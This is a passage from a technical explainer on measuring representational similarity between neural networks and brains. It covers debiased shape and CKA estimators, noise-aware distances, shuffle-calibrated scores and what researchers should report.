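where C is the covariance table. The remaining bias comes from the gap between the polynomial and the true square root. Relying more on high powers narrows the gap, but high moments vary a lot from sample to sample. The program therefore chooses the coefficients that minimize the variance plus the square of the worst possible bias, and the researcher can set a cap on the bias. The same two quantities give a confidence interval.

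#### Tests of the estimator

In simulations, the standard estimate greatly overstated similarity when the true shape cosine was low. The moment-based estimate stayed close to the truth but varied more. Its 95% confidence intervals missed the true value in only 2.3% of simulations, so they were somewhat wider than necessary.

For a test on real neurons, Pospisil and colleagues used recordings from the visual cortex of mice shown 2,800 images twice. Because the responses were very noisy, they kept only the 80 neurons with the clearest responses in each of seven recordings. They then created comparisons with known answers. The responses of two groups of 40 neurons to different images should have a shape cosine of 0, while one group's responses to two showings of the same images should have a shape cosine of 1.

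With 400 images, the moment-based estimate correctly indicated 0 in the first comparison, while the standard estimate was too high. In the second, the moment-based estimate was too low and less accurate than the standard one, and its confidence intervals covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

The team then compared different groups of 40 neurons responding to the same images. With 400 images, the estimates were near 0.5, but the intervals were too wide to be very informative. With all 2,800 images, the shape cosine was probably between 0.25 and 0.75, or an angle between 41 and 76 degrees. This interval is wide, but the standard method would have reported a single number without indicating its uncertainty.

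Artificial networks allow a better check because researchers can run as many images as they like. Pospisil and colleagues took 100 of the 2,048 neurons in the second-to-last layer of each of two ResNet-50 classifiers and used 432,064 images to establish the true similarity. On small samples, the standard estimate was up to three times too high, and it improved only slowly as more images were added. The moment-based estimate was close to the true value even with the fewest images.

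When the comparison was repeated on 1,000 random choices of neurons, with 50 images each time, the bias was smaller for groups with a higher participation ratio, a measure of dimensionality (correlation −0.31). In the random-network example, by contrast, more dimensions mean more bias. A simple correction for the number of dimensions may therefore fail, and researchers surveying representations could mistake differences in dimensionality for differences in similarity.

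#### Debiased CKA

CKA is easier to correct because its numerator is the sum of the squared singular values, which is the first moment, W₁. This sum has no square root, so estimating it doesn't require a polynomial. Debiased CKA estimates the numerator and both parts of the denominator using only pairs of different inputs. It can be slightly negative when two networks are unrelated.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 table with other random tables that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. According to an approximate formula they quote, ordinary CKA rises from about 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. Debiased CKA stayed near zero.

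They found the same problem when comparing image classifiers with human brain recordings. For magnetic recordings of brain activity, ordinary CKA was as high with the images shuffled as in the right order. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data and was positive, though small, only for brain scans in the right order. A high ordinary CKA between a network and a brain may therefore depend little on how either responds to particular images.

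### Noisy responses

A brain responds differently each time it sees the same image, as do some artificial networks, such as those that switch off neurons at random. If researchers want to compare only the average responses, this noise makes the measured distance too large, because it enlarges each cloud without adding to the overlap. Having too few inputs causes the opposite error. If the noise has ten times the variance of the signal, two networks with identical average responses have a measured shape cosine of 1/11 rather than 1, even with unlimited inputs.

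Pospisil and colleagues correct for this by showing each input twice. They estimate a cloud's squared size from the products of the first and second responses, so independent noise averages out. The overlap between the networks needs no correction because the noise in one is independent of the noise in the other.

Noise can also be worth comparing for its own sake. Whether a later layer can tell two images apart depends on how much their ranges of responses overlap, and not only on how far apart the average responses are. *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* therefore describes each response by its mean and by its noise covariance, a table of how much the neurons vary and how they vary together. For each input, let μ and ν be the two networks' mean responses, and Σ and Λ their noise covariances. The squared distance is

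d² = min over Q of the average over inputs of [ w‖μ − νQ‖² + (2 − w) B²(Σ, QᵀΛQ) ]

where B is the Bures distance, used earlier to compare kernel matrices. The same Q has to align the means and the noise for every input. At w = 2 the distance depends only on the means, and at w = 0 only on the noise.

When w = 1 and the noise is Gaussian, the term in brackets is the squared Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For a single neuron, B is the difference between the standard deviations. If the aligned means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 3, the squared distance for that input is 1² + (3 − 1)² = 5.

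The study tested the idea on 99 two-neuron networks built with the same average geometry but different amounts of noise and different correlations between the neurons. CKA, RSA and CCA could not recover how the networks differed in noise and correlation. The new distance could at w = 1 but not at w = 0, because without the mean responses to fix the orientation, a 90-degree rotation can make opposite correlations match.

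The study then compared the visual cortex of 31 mice. The noise differed more between animals than the average responses did when the mice saw six striped patterns, but less when they saw 119 natural scenes. Sampling bias could explain at least part of this reversal, because six average responses are much easier to align by rotation than 119.

A similar reversal appeared in variational autoencoders, networks that compress each image into a probability distribution over a few numbers. Untrained networks differed more in noise, and trained ones differed more in means. The study compared 1,800 trained autoencoders (over 1.6 million pairs). A network's training method and random seed could often be predicted from its nearest neighbors. In many cases, predictions of the training method were more accurate when the distance took noise into account.

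The study's third experiment tested 339 ResNet-18 classifiers on images with added noise. The classifiers had been trained on images with noisy patches of different sizes and strengths. Networks with the same training settings but different seeds tended to lie close together. The distance based on means arranged the networks clearly differently from the distance based on noise, so the noise carried information that the means lacked.

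These distances need more data than ordinary ones. For 100 neurons, the noise covariance has 5,050 distinct entries for each input, and researchers can estimate them only by repeating that input many times.

### Judging a value

Shuffling the rows of one table, typically a few hundred times, gives a baseline score for unrelated networks of the same size. If the inputs come in groups, such as frames from the same film clip, the shuffling has to keep each group together, because neighboring frames are not independent.

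Gröger and colleagues turn this baseline into a calibrated score. They set a threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. For a measure whose highest value is 1, a raw score s becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below the threshold. A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20.

When researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, the chance baseline must include the same search. Two models with 12 and 24 layers give 288 comparisons, and the best of 288 chance scores will usually be higher than a single chance score. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply the same shuffle to all the layers and record the best score each time.

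They used this method to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis on 1,024 captioned images. The layers had between 0.19 and 8 times as many neurons as inputs, so many comparisons were in the range where chance scores are high. The table shows how strongly the similarity between vision and language models correlated with the language models' ability.

| Measure | Model pairs | Before calibration | After calibration |
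|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| CKA | 48 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Shared nearest neighbors | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The 48 pairs all involve one family of vision models, DINOv2, because calibrating Procrustes takes a lot of computation. On these pairs, the trends in Procrustes and CKA weakened to a similar extent. (The paper lists CKA for these pairs as the RV coefficient, which is the same quantity for centered data.) All 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both global and neighbor-based measures, so the models are related even though the global trend weakened. The Procrustes score in this test was 1 minus the distance divided by the size of one cloud, so it may also reflect differences in size.

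Calibration, which rescales a score so that the average shuffled score becomes zero, does not recover the true shape distance. Suppose the matching neurons of two very wide networks have a correlation of 0.5, so the true shape cosine is 0.5 and the true CKA is 0.25. With far fewer inputs than neurons, both raw scores are close to 1. Calibration returns CKA to about 0.25, but it also lowers the shape cosine to 0.25, which is half its true value.

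A shuffled baseline tests whether two networks are related at all, which is rarely in doubt when both were trained on the same task. To test whether a change in training matters, researchers need a baseline of networks that differ only in random seed, as He and colleagues used for data augmentation. The baseline networks should have the same width and respond to the same inputs as the networks being compared, so that sampling affects both comparisons in similar ways. Researchers need several seeds because they can't estimate from a single pair how much the distance varies.

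Researchers can check the estimate further by finding Q on one half of the inputs and using it to measure the distance on the other half. The means used for centering, and any principal components, must also come from the first half. The ordinary estimate of ρ² is too low on average because Q overfits the sample. The held-out estimate is too high on average because a Q found from a sample can't align the whole population better than the best Q for that population. The true value therefore tends to lie between the two estimates, and a wide gap means there are too few inputs. For the unrelated layers of 512 neurons, fitting Q on 10,000 inputs gives an angle of about 79 degrees on those inputs and about 90 degrees on new ones.

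### What to report

A reader needs the following details to interpret a shape distance or compare it with another:

- Inputs: how many there were, where they came from, how often each was repeated, and how much the distance changes with a quarter of them.
- Normalization: whether the calculation centered each neuron, rescaled the whole cloud or each row, and whitened the data, with the value of α.
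- Dimension reduction: the original number of neurons, the number of components kept, and their share of the variance in each network.
- Variant: the exact formula, including whether it squares the distance, keeps size, allows reflections or flattens convolutional layers, and whether it corrects for sampling bias.
- Baseline: the scores for shuffled inputs and for different seeds, with the number of shuffles and seeds, and the result on held-out inputs.
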